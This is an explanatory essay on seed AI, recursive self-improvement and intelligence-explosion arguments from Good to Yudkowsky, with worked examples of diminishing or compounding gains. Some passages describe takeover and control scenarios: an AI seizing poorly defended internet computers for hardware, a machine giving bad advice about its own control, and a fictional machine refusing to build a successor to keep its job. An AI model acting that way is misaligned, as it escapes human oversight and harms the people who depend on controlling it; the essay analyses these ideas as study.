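# Seed AI and the Gradual Automation of AI Research: Early Predictions Compared with What Happened

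## What do "seed AI" and "self-improvement" mean?

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) built from the start to understand and improve its own design. It begins with modest ability, and each improvement should make it better at finding the next one. The general name for this process is recursive self-improvement. If the process ran quickly and repeated many times, the result would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Writers call a takeoff "fast" or "slow" depending on how long they expect it to last, with estimates ranging from days to decades.

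The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. He had in mind machines that design better machines, not a program that edits itself. The term "seed AI" came a generation later from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. These ideas were speculative for a long time, but AI systems now do some of the work of building new AI systems, and companies have adopted the old vocabulary, though not always in the same sense. *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and concedes that "we are not there yet". *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. These statements can both be true, because Anthropic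 means the complete process and OpenAI means its beginnings.

### What makes self-improvement recursive

Many programs change themselves without getting better. A computer virus, for example, may rewrite its own code to escape detection and still do exactly what it did before. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) distinguished this kind of change from ordinary self-improvement, in which a program tunes itself to do a task better but soon hits diminishing returns. He called self-improvement "recursive" only when a system "gets better at getting better".

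His example of a loop that falls short of this is a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If someone runs it on its own code, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3% (these figures are illustrative). After a few more passes it would stop getting faster, because each new version applies the same optimizations as the original, only more quickly.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Duan et al., 2026) distinguishes between "structural" and "effective" recursion. Recursion is structural when a revision that the system inherits controls a later round of improvement. It is effective only when it yields better successors on comparable budgets and under independent assessment. Yampolskiy's optimizer is structurally recursive but quickly stops being effective. The budget condition matters because almost any system does better with more computing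 power, and a system that improves only because it was given more memory has not become better at making improvements.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) drew a similar distinction using human culture. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so culture grows faster and faster, but the brains that acquire the knowledge stay about the same. He called such a process weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains improve the intelligence that produces them. Since a seed AI would start out very weak, he thought the history of culture gave no assurance that its early progress would be as fast as exponential or that its later progress would be no faster. J. S. Hall pointed out that humans might manage to create an AI as capable as themselves, which could do the same, without either being capable of unlimited self-improvement.

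### Code, weights and scaffold

People write the instructions that a traditional program follows. To make a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, people write a program that trains the model, and the training produces most of the model's ability.

The training program can be short. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that builds and runs a small ChatGPT-style model with about 8,000 lines of code. Training for four hours on a rented machine with eight specialized chips costs roughly $100 and produces a model that can hold a conversation. Training for twelve hours produces one slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Frontier companies need far more code, but the division of labor is the same.

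Those 8,000 lines set up a network of numbers, called weights, and train it to predict the next piece of a text. The program measures the error in each prediction, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights, and later models have many more. Nobody wrote the weights by hand, but they hold most of what the model can do. The code contains no rules of French grammar, for example, and no list of capital cities.

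A model on its own only takes in text and puts out text. To make it do a job, developers wrap it in a scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), an ordinary program that gives the model prompts, tools and memory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also counts the rules for when to stop as part of the scaffold. A model that a scaffold runs in a loop, so that it can look at files, run code and decide what to do next, is an agent.

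*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair of weights θ and scaffold Σ. The agent can improve through a change in its weights, from θ<sub>t</sub> to θ<sub>t+1</sub>, which is slower but consolidates the gain across many tasks, or through a change in its scaffold, from Σ<sub>t</sub> to Σ<sub>t+1</sub>, which is usually faster and easier to undo.

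### What "rewriting its own source code" would mean

For a hand-written program, self-improvement means that the AI reads its code, finds a routine that does something badly, writes a better one and runs that instead. Yudkowsky described the understanding this would take. At a fairly early stage, the AI would grasp that two differently written versions of the same routine share a purpose. At the most advanced stage, it could trace its general idea of intelligence down to its own "source code and stored data". Including stored data was sensible, since it makes up nearly all of today's models.

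A language model with access to all its own files could read its training program and perhaps improve it, as a good engineer might. But editing the program would not change the model that made the edits. Someone or something would have to run the training again, which would produce another model.

It could also edit its scaffold, and those edits could take effect at the next step. This is the closest modern counterpart to the old picture, but it probably has a limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a mathematical argument about agents that write software. In that argument, rewriting the scaffold can widen the range of changes an agent can produce without changing any weights. But the argument also assumes that for any given weights W, there is a best quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. Once new scaffolds stop widening the range, the gains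 shrink and quality levels off at or below V*(W). This result is derived from assumptions rather than measured, but the assumption of a ceiling is natural because better tools and notes help a model use the ability it has.

The model could also open the file that holds its weights, but it would find billions of numbers with no comments or named routines. Researchers can link some abilities to parts of a network, but they cannot revise a model's general competence by hand the way a programmer revises a function. They have to train the model further. A system can even train itself during use, which Chen and colleagues discuss as test-time training. Even then, the system supplies examples and a measure of success, and the training procedure finds the new weights, so the system is not writing them the way a programmer writes code.

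### The stages of building a model

Running the training program is only one part of producing a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes development as a series of stages that often overlap and repeat, and that depend on different resources: the main training run needs vast computing power, while preparing data still takes a lot of human labor. The full development pipeline, including the work that comes before any data collection, looks roughly like this:

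- Ideas: researchers decide which problems to work on and which experiments deserve computing time.
- Data: developers and data workers collect, clean and filter the training material, and write or generate more of it.
- Code: engineers write the software that trains, tests and runs the model.
- Hardware: companies design and make chips, build data centers and supply them with electricity.
- Training: the training program sets the weights, first on a broad mass of data and then on narrower examples of good behavior.
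- Evaluation: testers measure what the model can do and look for failures and dangers.
- Correction: developers trace the faults that testing exposed and fix them with new data, further training or a different scaffold.
- Release: the company decides who may use the model, puts it into service, and then monitors and updates it.

Karpathy's *nanochat* covers much of this pipeline on a tiny scale. According to the project's own description, it includes cutting the text into pieces, training, evaluation, and a web page where a user can talk to the resulting model. It does not include making the chips or deciding what is worth trying. An AI that rewrote every line of its training program would have directly changed one stage of the pipeline and left several others as they were.

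### Changing oneself and building a successor

Self-modification is when a system changes its own code or weights. For example, a coding agent halfway through a long job might notice that it keeps repeating tests, edit its scaffold to keep a log of them, and work from that log from the next step on. This changes the system even though its weights stay the same.

In successor-building, a system helps to make a different, later system. For example, a model might spend several months writing training examples and repairing code for the model that its company will release next year. The working model is no more capable at the end of those months than it was at the start, and the company may well retire it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models doing work of this kind, including evaluating checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through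 training.

Either can be recursive but doesn't have to be. The agent's log is a lasting improvement, but *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) would call it recursive only if it changed how the agent produces, judges or accepts later changes. Likewise, when one model helps build the next, the improvement becomes recursive if the new model is better at helping to build the one after it.

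A scaffold edit can take effect in seconds without anyone seeing it, unless someone has set up a check. A successor model has to go through training, evaluation and release, which gives people several chances to stop it. It also gets its goals from its own training, so they may not match those of the model that helped build it.

The distinction between self-modification and building a successor blurs in extreme cases. Yampolskiy noticed that a program that kept improving itself would eventually replace most of its original code, and he asked what "self" could then refer to. He suggested that such a system is really trying to create a different system that is better at pursuing the same goals. For current systems, it is usually easy to tell the two apart because each model has its own weights.

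### Three questions that early accounts ran together

Yudkowsky (1999), in the mailing-list message *Re: AI*, defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to invent nanotechnology. The online forum LessWrong later made explicit that this happens "without human intervention".

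Definitions like these specify that the improvement changes the source code and that the AI chooses the changes. They give no timetable for how fast the gains come, but the only limit they place on the gains is the hardware. What changes, who chooses the changes, and how fast the gains come can vary independently, so these parts of the definition don't have to be accepted or rejected together.

The survey by Chen and colleagues most clearly separates what a system improves from who approves the improvement, and it sorts 1,250 recent papers on self-improvement by both. A system may improve its behavior in use, its training, the test that judges it, or research itself. A person may review each change, people may audit the results of an automatic test, or there may be no human review. Any of these kinds of review can go with any kind of improvement, but in nearly all the work the survey found,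 people audit the results of an automatic test. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper treated who does the improving as a matter of degree. In one of his intermediate stages, the AI has taken over a significant share of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives almost all the progress.

Neither answer determines how fast AI improves. Yampolskiy's optimizer works on its own code with no human help, and its gains die out within a few rounds. In one of the futures that Anthropic describes, people still set research directions and judge results while the gains compound. In another, AI systems run the whole process, but the pace depends largely on the supply of computing power, so an AI lab with no human researchers could still spend months waiting for chips.

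| Case | What changes | Who chooses the changes | How the gains come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's seed AI (1999) | Source code and architecture | The AI | Round after round, up to the limits of hardware |
| Yampolskiy's optimizer | Its own source code | The program | 20%, then 3%, then nothing |
| Agent that edits its scaffold for a person to approve | Scaffold | Agent proposes, person decides | At once, but probably up to a ceiling |
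| Model that helps build next year's model | The successor's data, code and weights | People set the goals and approve the release | One step per generation of models |

Evidence on one of these questions is often weak evidence on the others. For example, even if an AI writes most of a company's code, the company's engineers may still choose every goal. Its next model may also arrive no sooner, if chips or testing are causing the delay.

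## What did I. J. Good predict?

I. J. Good wrote about machine intelligence in four texts published between 1951 and 1965. Later writers mostly quote one paragraph from the last, but the earlier texts show how he arrived at the ideas in that paragraph and contain claims missing from it.

Good had worked with some of the first electronic computers. According to *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good took his doctorate at Cambridge in 1941 and then joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, where he was for a time the main statistician in a team led by Alan Turing. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that the two men discussed intelligent machines and automatic chess players there.

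### From a book review to an "explosion"

The earliest text is Good's review of *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, a book by the physicist Douglas Hartree (Good, 1951). Good wrote that a machine would probably cross the threshold from being a person's intellectual inferior to being a superior if it "could do its own programming". He made the remark in a single sentence, in a column of *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951). Hartree had left open whether future machines would "think for themselves". Good replied that if they could, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, given a suitable program and a supply of random numbers.

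This is a claim about a threshold, but Good did not say what would happen after a machine crossed it or what he meant by "its own programming". Programming at the time meant turning a calculation into instructions for the machine, so he may have meant that the machine could write the instructions for each new problem. That is a more limited ability than rewriting whatever makes it intelligent. Still, he cited this review when he wrote about an explosion in both of his texts from the 1960s, so he evidently saw it as the start of the idea.

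Good described the explosion in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture was about the brain and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed. On the last page, Good predicted that once someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, he wrote. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

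Good also thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was somewhere near "the critical size". He did not define the term, which physicists use for the amount of nuclear fuel needed to sustain a chain reaction. He presumably meant the size at which the explosion could begin. If machines become useful only near that size, people get almost no time with moderately good ones. Good concluded that the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short.

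That conclusion assumes that machines below the critical size would be of little use, and Good gave no evidence for this. If they became useful at a tenth of that size, people might have decades to work with them and adapt before the explosion, even if the explosion itself was quick. Good seems to have understood this. Although he expected a sudden change, he called for more work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because it would "lengthen the transition period" and give people a chance to adapt.

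Earlier in the lecture, Good described something close to the modern idea of recursive improvement, but he didn't connect it to the intelligence explosion. He said that an organization learns if it modifies its procedure in light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. Its method for making these changes is itself a procedure, which he called "type II", and the organization might learn to improve that too, and so on upward. This is much the same as Yampolskiy's "gets better at getting better", but Good used it to explain the layers of the human cortex. He also saw that a machine that rewards itself for better ideas needs a way to recognize them. A statistician could supply a measure of success for sorting points into clusters, but for harder problems the best Good could suggest was some measure of simplicity, even a poor one.

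Good's next text, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, was a short 1962 essay in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly baked ideas" that he helped to edit. Good reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of them were spent in human form, so the main problem was probably to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could educate the baby Newton machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

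In this version, the explosion is in science. A note defines "explosive" as far faster than any science had developed before. Good imagined medicine making "giant strides every month" while human scientists played a smaller role. This could happen even if the machines stopped improving fairly soon, because many tireless machines as capable as Newton would greatly speed up research.

### The argument of 1965, step by step

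The famous paper came out in 1965, though Good had finished the first draft two years earlier. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, moved from a definition to an explosion in two sentences. Written out, the argument runs:

- An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
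- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
- There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers every intellectual activity, including machine design, so he never has to show that a machine that is brilliant at other things would also be good at design. But this means that the argument does not apply to a machine with gaps in its abilities. A machine could beat every mathematician and chess player and still have poor judgment about which designs to try. It would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and nothing about its successors would follow from his argument.

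The definition also compares the machine with one person at a time, but large groups of people design computers. A machine could outdo each engineer at a company and still be slower than all of them together. Good might have answered with a point from his 1962 essay, in which he expected intelligent machines to communicate much faster than a human committee, which has to use speech, so that several machines could act as one.

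Designing machines is an intellectual activity, but finding out whether a design works usually means building something and testing it, which takes time and money as well as intelligence. Good accepted this for his own machine. He wrote that its design would have to come from successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. A very intelligent machine might need fewer experiments than people do, but it would probably still need some.

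Good's inference that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to better machines is stronger than it looks. People would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If it is far better at design than they are, it should be able to improve on their design. The inference fails if the first machine is already about as good as a machine can be, but there is no obvious reason why it would be. It also fails if the machine can design a successor but doesn't. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job.

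The last step of Good's argument is the weakest, because each machine could design a better one without causing an intelligence explosion. The gains can shrink each time, as they did for Yampolskiy's optimizer. If each gain were half the size of the last, every machine would still design a better one, as Good said it could, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first.

The gains could also hold up but take longer and longer to arrive. Suppose that each machine is twice as able as the one before and does design work twice as fast, and that the first doubling takes a year. How long the later doublings take depends on how much harder each one is than the last (the figures here are purely illustrative):

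| Difficulty of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the second doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as hard | 9 months | 27 days | Under 4 years |
| Twice as hard | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 times as hard | 18 months | 38 years | 113 years |

Each row ends with a machine about a thousand times as able as the first, and each is consistent with Good's argument up to the word "unquestionably". Only the top row speeds up. The middle row shows steady exponential growth, which many people would still call an explosion, but the bottom row slows down. To rule out the bottom row, Good needed the unstated premise that improvements do not get harder faster than the extra ability can make up for. Later writers expressed this condition mathematically as a critical point.

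### Did Good have reasons for the missing premise?

Good discussed the cost of building intelligent machines. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that, if someone could build one, a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

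He gave no calculation for this, but it fits his other arguments. In the same paper he argued that a baby's ability to become familiar with the world around it is more remarkable than anything that comes later in its intellectual development. Because lower animals can do nearly as well, he expected most of the struggle to be in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape. He made a similar point with the baby Newton in 1962. If nature needed only a small change to get from an ape to a person, or from an ordinary person to a genius, engineers might need only a small change too.

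This is a reasonable argument that machines would not stall at the human level, but a much weaker one about what comes after. Evolution provides no examples of minds far beyond Newton's, so we can't infer from it whether the next improvement would be easy or nearly impossible for the tenth machine in the series.

In a note to the 1962 essay, Good raised a possible obstacle. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have problems of organization that it could not overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", much as businesses and countries can be too large. That would explain why people are not more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, for example that a person with a much larger head would be top-heavy, which is not a problem for a machine the size of a building.

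At the end of the essay, an editor of the anthology added a further objection that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is not a good one, but the general point is still valid.

### Better machines rather than better source code

In all of Good's accounts of the explosion, the main process is what would now count as successor-building. In his 1959 account, people have a machine design a better machine. In the 1962 account, they ask it for a larger and cheaper one. In the 1965 account, an ultraintelligent machine designs better machines, and Good added that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

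Good introduced self-modification as a workaround. In 1962 he wrote that if a selfish machine did not want to replace itself, people could let it improve itself, "for example, by becoming larger". In 1965 he had it improve "by acquiring new equipment", and he expected it to change gradually in this way until nobody would recognize it. Both are changes to hardware and do not involve a program that reads its own source code and writes a better version. He came closest to that idea in his 1951 remark about programming, but there he was describing how able a machine would have to be to match a person. Barrat paraphrases the explosion as the work of a machine that "repeatedly self-improved, or simply made smarter machines", which puts Good's workaround before his main idea.

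By 1965, Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural net, though in 1951 he had thought that a suitable program on existing hardware might be enough. He changed his view because the brain does many things in parallel, and a machine would probably have to do the same. The net's ability would lie mostly in the strengths of its connections, which correspond to what are now called weights, so it would have been strange for him to emphasize source code. He suggested that each artificial neuron could have a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, and that two neurons would be strongly connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency.

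The machine would learn the strengths of its connections from experience, through positive and negative reinforcement, and teaching it would be like teaching a child. Good proposed that each connection should have a fixed set of possible strengths. A connection that had helped to make a neuron fire, or to keep it from firing, would have a small chance of going up one step in strength, and one that had gone unused for some time would have a small chance of going down one step. The chances had to be small, or the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful. The net would also be able to use an ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system.

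He also thought the machine would have to be very good with ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He suspected that ordinary language, rather than formal logic, was essential to scientific imagination. But he did not think engineers would have to solve every problem about meaning first, since a neural net might learn meanings by reinforcement, much as a child does.

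### People and machines before the threshold

In 1965, Good wrote that until a machine became ultraintelligent, people and machines working in a very close relationship would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats. His example was chess, where the machine was faster and more accurate at routine calculation and the person had more imagination. He expected this division of labor to change, because many ideas that take imagination for an amateur are routine for a master, and routine thinking can be programmed. He thought the same was true of other kinds of thinking.

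This period of joint work mattered to Good's forecast because someone would have to pay for the ultraintelligent machine. He calculated that simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars. He measured the machine's value in a unit he invented, the keynes, named after an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million keynes, though he noted that "the sign is uncertain". But he doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of one keynes, and thought that even this might be hard to get without building the machine first. He hoped that what people and machines achieved together by about 1980 would persuade funders to give large grants.

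In Good's account, progress before the threshold comes partly from a feedback loop in which machines that are useful to people attract funds for better machines. This is hard to reconcile with his 1959 claim that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the critical size. He could have replied that a chess player's electronic assistant is not a mechanical brain. But he expected a very short transition because he thought people would not have very good machines until shortly before they had exceedingly good ones. That reason would be much weaker if people and machines together were already producing the best intellectual work in the world.

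### His dates, and what he expected if he was wrong

Good gave a date or a range of dates in each of his three main texts on the intelligence explosion. In the IBM lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1988. This guess assumed that it would be done within a hundred years, which he thought was more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed that machines that could transform science would arrive in 1978, twenty years after the lecture. In 1965 he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

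These forecasts don't contradict one another, since someone whose best guess is 1978 should also be fairly confident of success by 2000. But they aren't forecasts of quite the same thing, because a "really useful" brain need not be as capable as a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, unless nothing below the critical size is useful, as Good claimed in 1959. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades.

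He was also less certain than the word "unquestionably" suggests. In the 1962 essay he wrote that people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for information retrieval and other work that needs an immense memory but little intelligence. He expected that even these would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading methods. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of what they wrote would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

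Good thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling of this kind. If it had one, he thought the main hope for an explosive development in science would be specially bred men and women of greater genius than anyone before them, and that the ceiling might last only until they began working on it.

### Keeping the machine under control

Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many people who quote this line leave out the condition. It is harder to meet than it sounds, because a machine that was not already docile might give bad advice about how to control it, and people much less intelligent than the machine could have trouble noticing.

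As early as 1959, Good wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he wanted there to be eventually only one machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He thought that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. By 1970 he was proposing that people start an association to deal with the dangers.

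The 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good had changed his mind by 1998, when he wrote a biographical note on receiving an award for his work on computers. In the note, which Barrat later found, Good wrote about himself in the third person and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

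## When did the prediction become one about a program rewriting its own code?

A year after Good's paper, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a program that improves itself. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the one-paragraph passage. Yudkowsky was the writer who built a whole forecast on the idea, between 1999 and 2008. He also attached Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" to it.

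Minsky thought that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognize an improvement when it found one. If it also had a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. He thought the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" for this, because they could only improve programs much simpler than themselves. Once people had devised programs that could do it, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin.

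Minsky was describing self-modification, whereas Good had mostly described machines building their successors. Minsky's threshold was also much lower, since his program only had to understand itself a little, while Good's first machine had to surpass every person at everything. Minsky expected intelligence to grow as the machine improved itself and its model of itself, until people began to see in it what they call "consciousness" and "intuition". But he gave no reason to expect that the process would be rapid, or that it wouldn't stall after a few rounds.

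His second condition is hard to meet. A program that sorts numbers can check whether a new version is faster by timing it, but a program for solving problems in general needs a test of general problem-solving, and nobody had one. Good had the same difficulty in 1959, when the best measure of success he could suggest for hard problems was simplicity.

### Vinge's four routes

The next influential account was *Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He quoted Good's paragraph at length and praised it for capturing "the essence of the runaway". Vinge listed four ways in which people might create an intelligence greater than their own: computers might become "awake", a large network might do so together with its users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain.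 None of these routes requires a program to rewrite its own code, and three of them depend on better hardware. Vinge based his dates on the hardware trend and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

He argued for a runaway by analogy with evolution. Natural selection has to try out each change in the world, but people can try things in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. An intelligence that ran such trials faster still would outpace people in the same way, and it would also create even greater intelligences, each sooner than the last. This adds to Good's argument a reason for the speed, but mental trials are useful only if the machine's picture of the world is accurate.

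Vinge thought the human era would be over within a month or two of the event, or perhaps a day or two. He expected "intelligence amplification", his name for people working ever more closely with computers, to be a much easier way to get there than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He guessed that someone with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

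He also described how the prediction could fail. If brains were far more powerful than most experts believed, hardware might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. People would have some very powerful machines but no runaway progress. This scenario is again about building successors, because progress depends on automating the design of the next generation of machines.

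### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky's early view was close to Vinge's. In 1996 he asked what would happen, if computing power doubles every eighteen months, once "computers are doing the research" and machines design faster machines. In 2008 he quoted this question in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson and said it now sounded "horrifyingly naive" to him. By then he considered hardware one of the least interesting parts of the subject. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

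The prediction had taken this form by 1999, when Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a seed AI by its ability to understand and rewrite its own source code. He developed the idea in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), an online document about building complete minds capable of open-ended self-improvement, and then in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he wrote in 2002 and published in 2007.

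Yudkowsky's 2002 paper is more cautious than the idea's reputation suggests. Most of it is about how people might build a general intelligence in the first place, and he warned that recursive self-improvement was "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". Minsky had expected intelligence to emerge from self-improvement, but Yudkowsky thought a simple program could not rewrite itself into a mind and would need a good deal of intelligence to begin with.

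He described the handover from people to the AI as gradual. At first, the programmers are responsible for every component. Suppose the AI then improves the routine that stores its memories. The AI is now partly responsible for that routine, so anything that later makes it more intelligent, including work by the programmers, gives it a chance to improve the routine again. That second improvement need not lead to a third. If the AI has taken over only a few small components, its improvements will add much less than the programmers' direct work.

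Yudkowsky listed four stages in this handover, and even in the last of them the programmers are better at improving the AI than the AI is. He stopped there, saying that the next stages, which would obviously be the AI equaling and then surpassing the programmers, were "taboo" in the field. At some point, progress could continue without human programmers, because making all the improvements it could see would leave the AI intelligent enough to see more. He admitted that "we have no idea" where that point lies, or how fast progress would be beyond it.

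The popular version omits much of this, including the long period in which programmers do nearly all the work. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that probably starts with minimal intelligence and evolves to human level or beyond by rewriting its own code many times without human intervention.

### Why he expected a sharp change

Yudkowsky's first reason was that a program can have access to its own code. People can remember a birthday party, but they can't watch their brains store the memory, let alone edit the process. He also thought people were bad at programming because they have no natural sense for it, and he compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex, working one pixel at a time. He thought programmers could give an AI a sense for code comparable to human sight, and that it might then surpass people at programming while still behind them in other respects.

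His second reason was that an AI's improvements would also improve the process that makes them. In a 2008 post in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, he imagined asking an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming task, but the AI uses such a method itself. It can switch to the new one and bring a better memory to its next task, which may be another improvement. He had argued in 2002, and argued again in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in 2008, that human culture had never improved the brain itself in this way.

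Yudkowsky illustrated the effect with a $100 bond that pays 10% a year. If the owner spends the interest, it adds up to $300 over thirty years. If the owner reinvests each payment in more bonds, the gain is about $1,645. In the first case the total, y, grows in proportion to time, so y = mt, where m is the yearly payment. In the second, the total grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate. For a starting value of 1, the solution is the exponential curve y = e<sup>mt</sup>. Yudkowsky used this equation to show that old trends are a poor guide once a process's output feeds back into the process. He did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such an equation.

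Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, challenged this reasoning on a mailing list in 2006. He argued that language and the axiomatic method had improved human thought itself, so culture already improves the thinking that produces further improvements. Yudkowsky replied that Baum should try thinking his neurons into running at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200. He conceded that much of the brain's "software" might be cultural, but believed changes at deeper levels were more powerful.

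Baum's examples show that the line between strong and weak self-improvement is less clear than the 2002 paper suggests. If mathematics made people better at inventing more mathematics, it changed something in the people doing the inventing. The difference seems to be how much of itself a mind can change. Thousands of years of culture have not made neurons any faster, but a program can move to a faster chip as soon as someone builds one.

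The third reason was speed and size. Yudkowsky noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can carry out billions of steps in sequence. Over about five million years, evolution gave humans roughly six times as much prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, as a typical primate of the same size would have. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. An AI also doesn't have to wait for better chips if it can get more of them. In 2008 he imagined an AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

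A program can also be copied, but Yudkowsky put more weight on enlarging a single mind. He argued that four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human, and that people work in large groups only because they can't build one big human. He expected advanced AIs to share memories and skills directly, so the distinction between a group and an individual might not mean much to them.

More hardware could produce a jump even without any clever rewriting. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI improving so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents a great many. Yudkowsky suggested that ten thousand times the computing power might only make it ten times faster at improving itself. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and each later improvement would run on all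 the new machines. But this jump depends on computers that other people have built, and it happens only once.

### The compiler that compiles itself

Programs could access their own code long before 2008, but this had not led to rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky explained why in the November 2008 post *Recursion Magic*. His example was an optimizing compiler, a program that translates code written by people into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. The optimized program must still give the same output for the same input.

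If someone writes such a compiler in the language it compiles and runs it on its own source code, the result is a faster compiler, but like Yampolskiy's optimizer, it has no new optimizations to apply. Using it to compile the same source code again produces an identical compiler, so the speed improves only once.

Yudkowsky saw a flaw in this and corrected it. Some compilers might have so many possible optimizations to search through that they run out of time. A faster version would get further in the same time and find optimizations that the original missed. Suppose that the original can make a program 20% faster, and that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching (he said this was unrealistic). The first product runs at 1.2 times the original speed, so it does 1.2 times as much searching and achieves a gain of 1.2 × 20%, or 24%. The next achieves 1.24 × 20%, or 24.8%. In general:

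new speed = 1 + 0.2 × current speed

The speed settles at 1.25, where the two sides are equal. The compiler never gets more than 25% faster than it was at the start, because each gain leads to another only a fifth as large.

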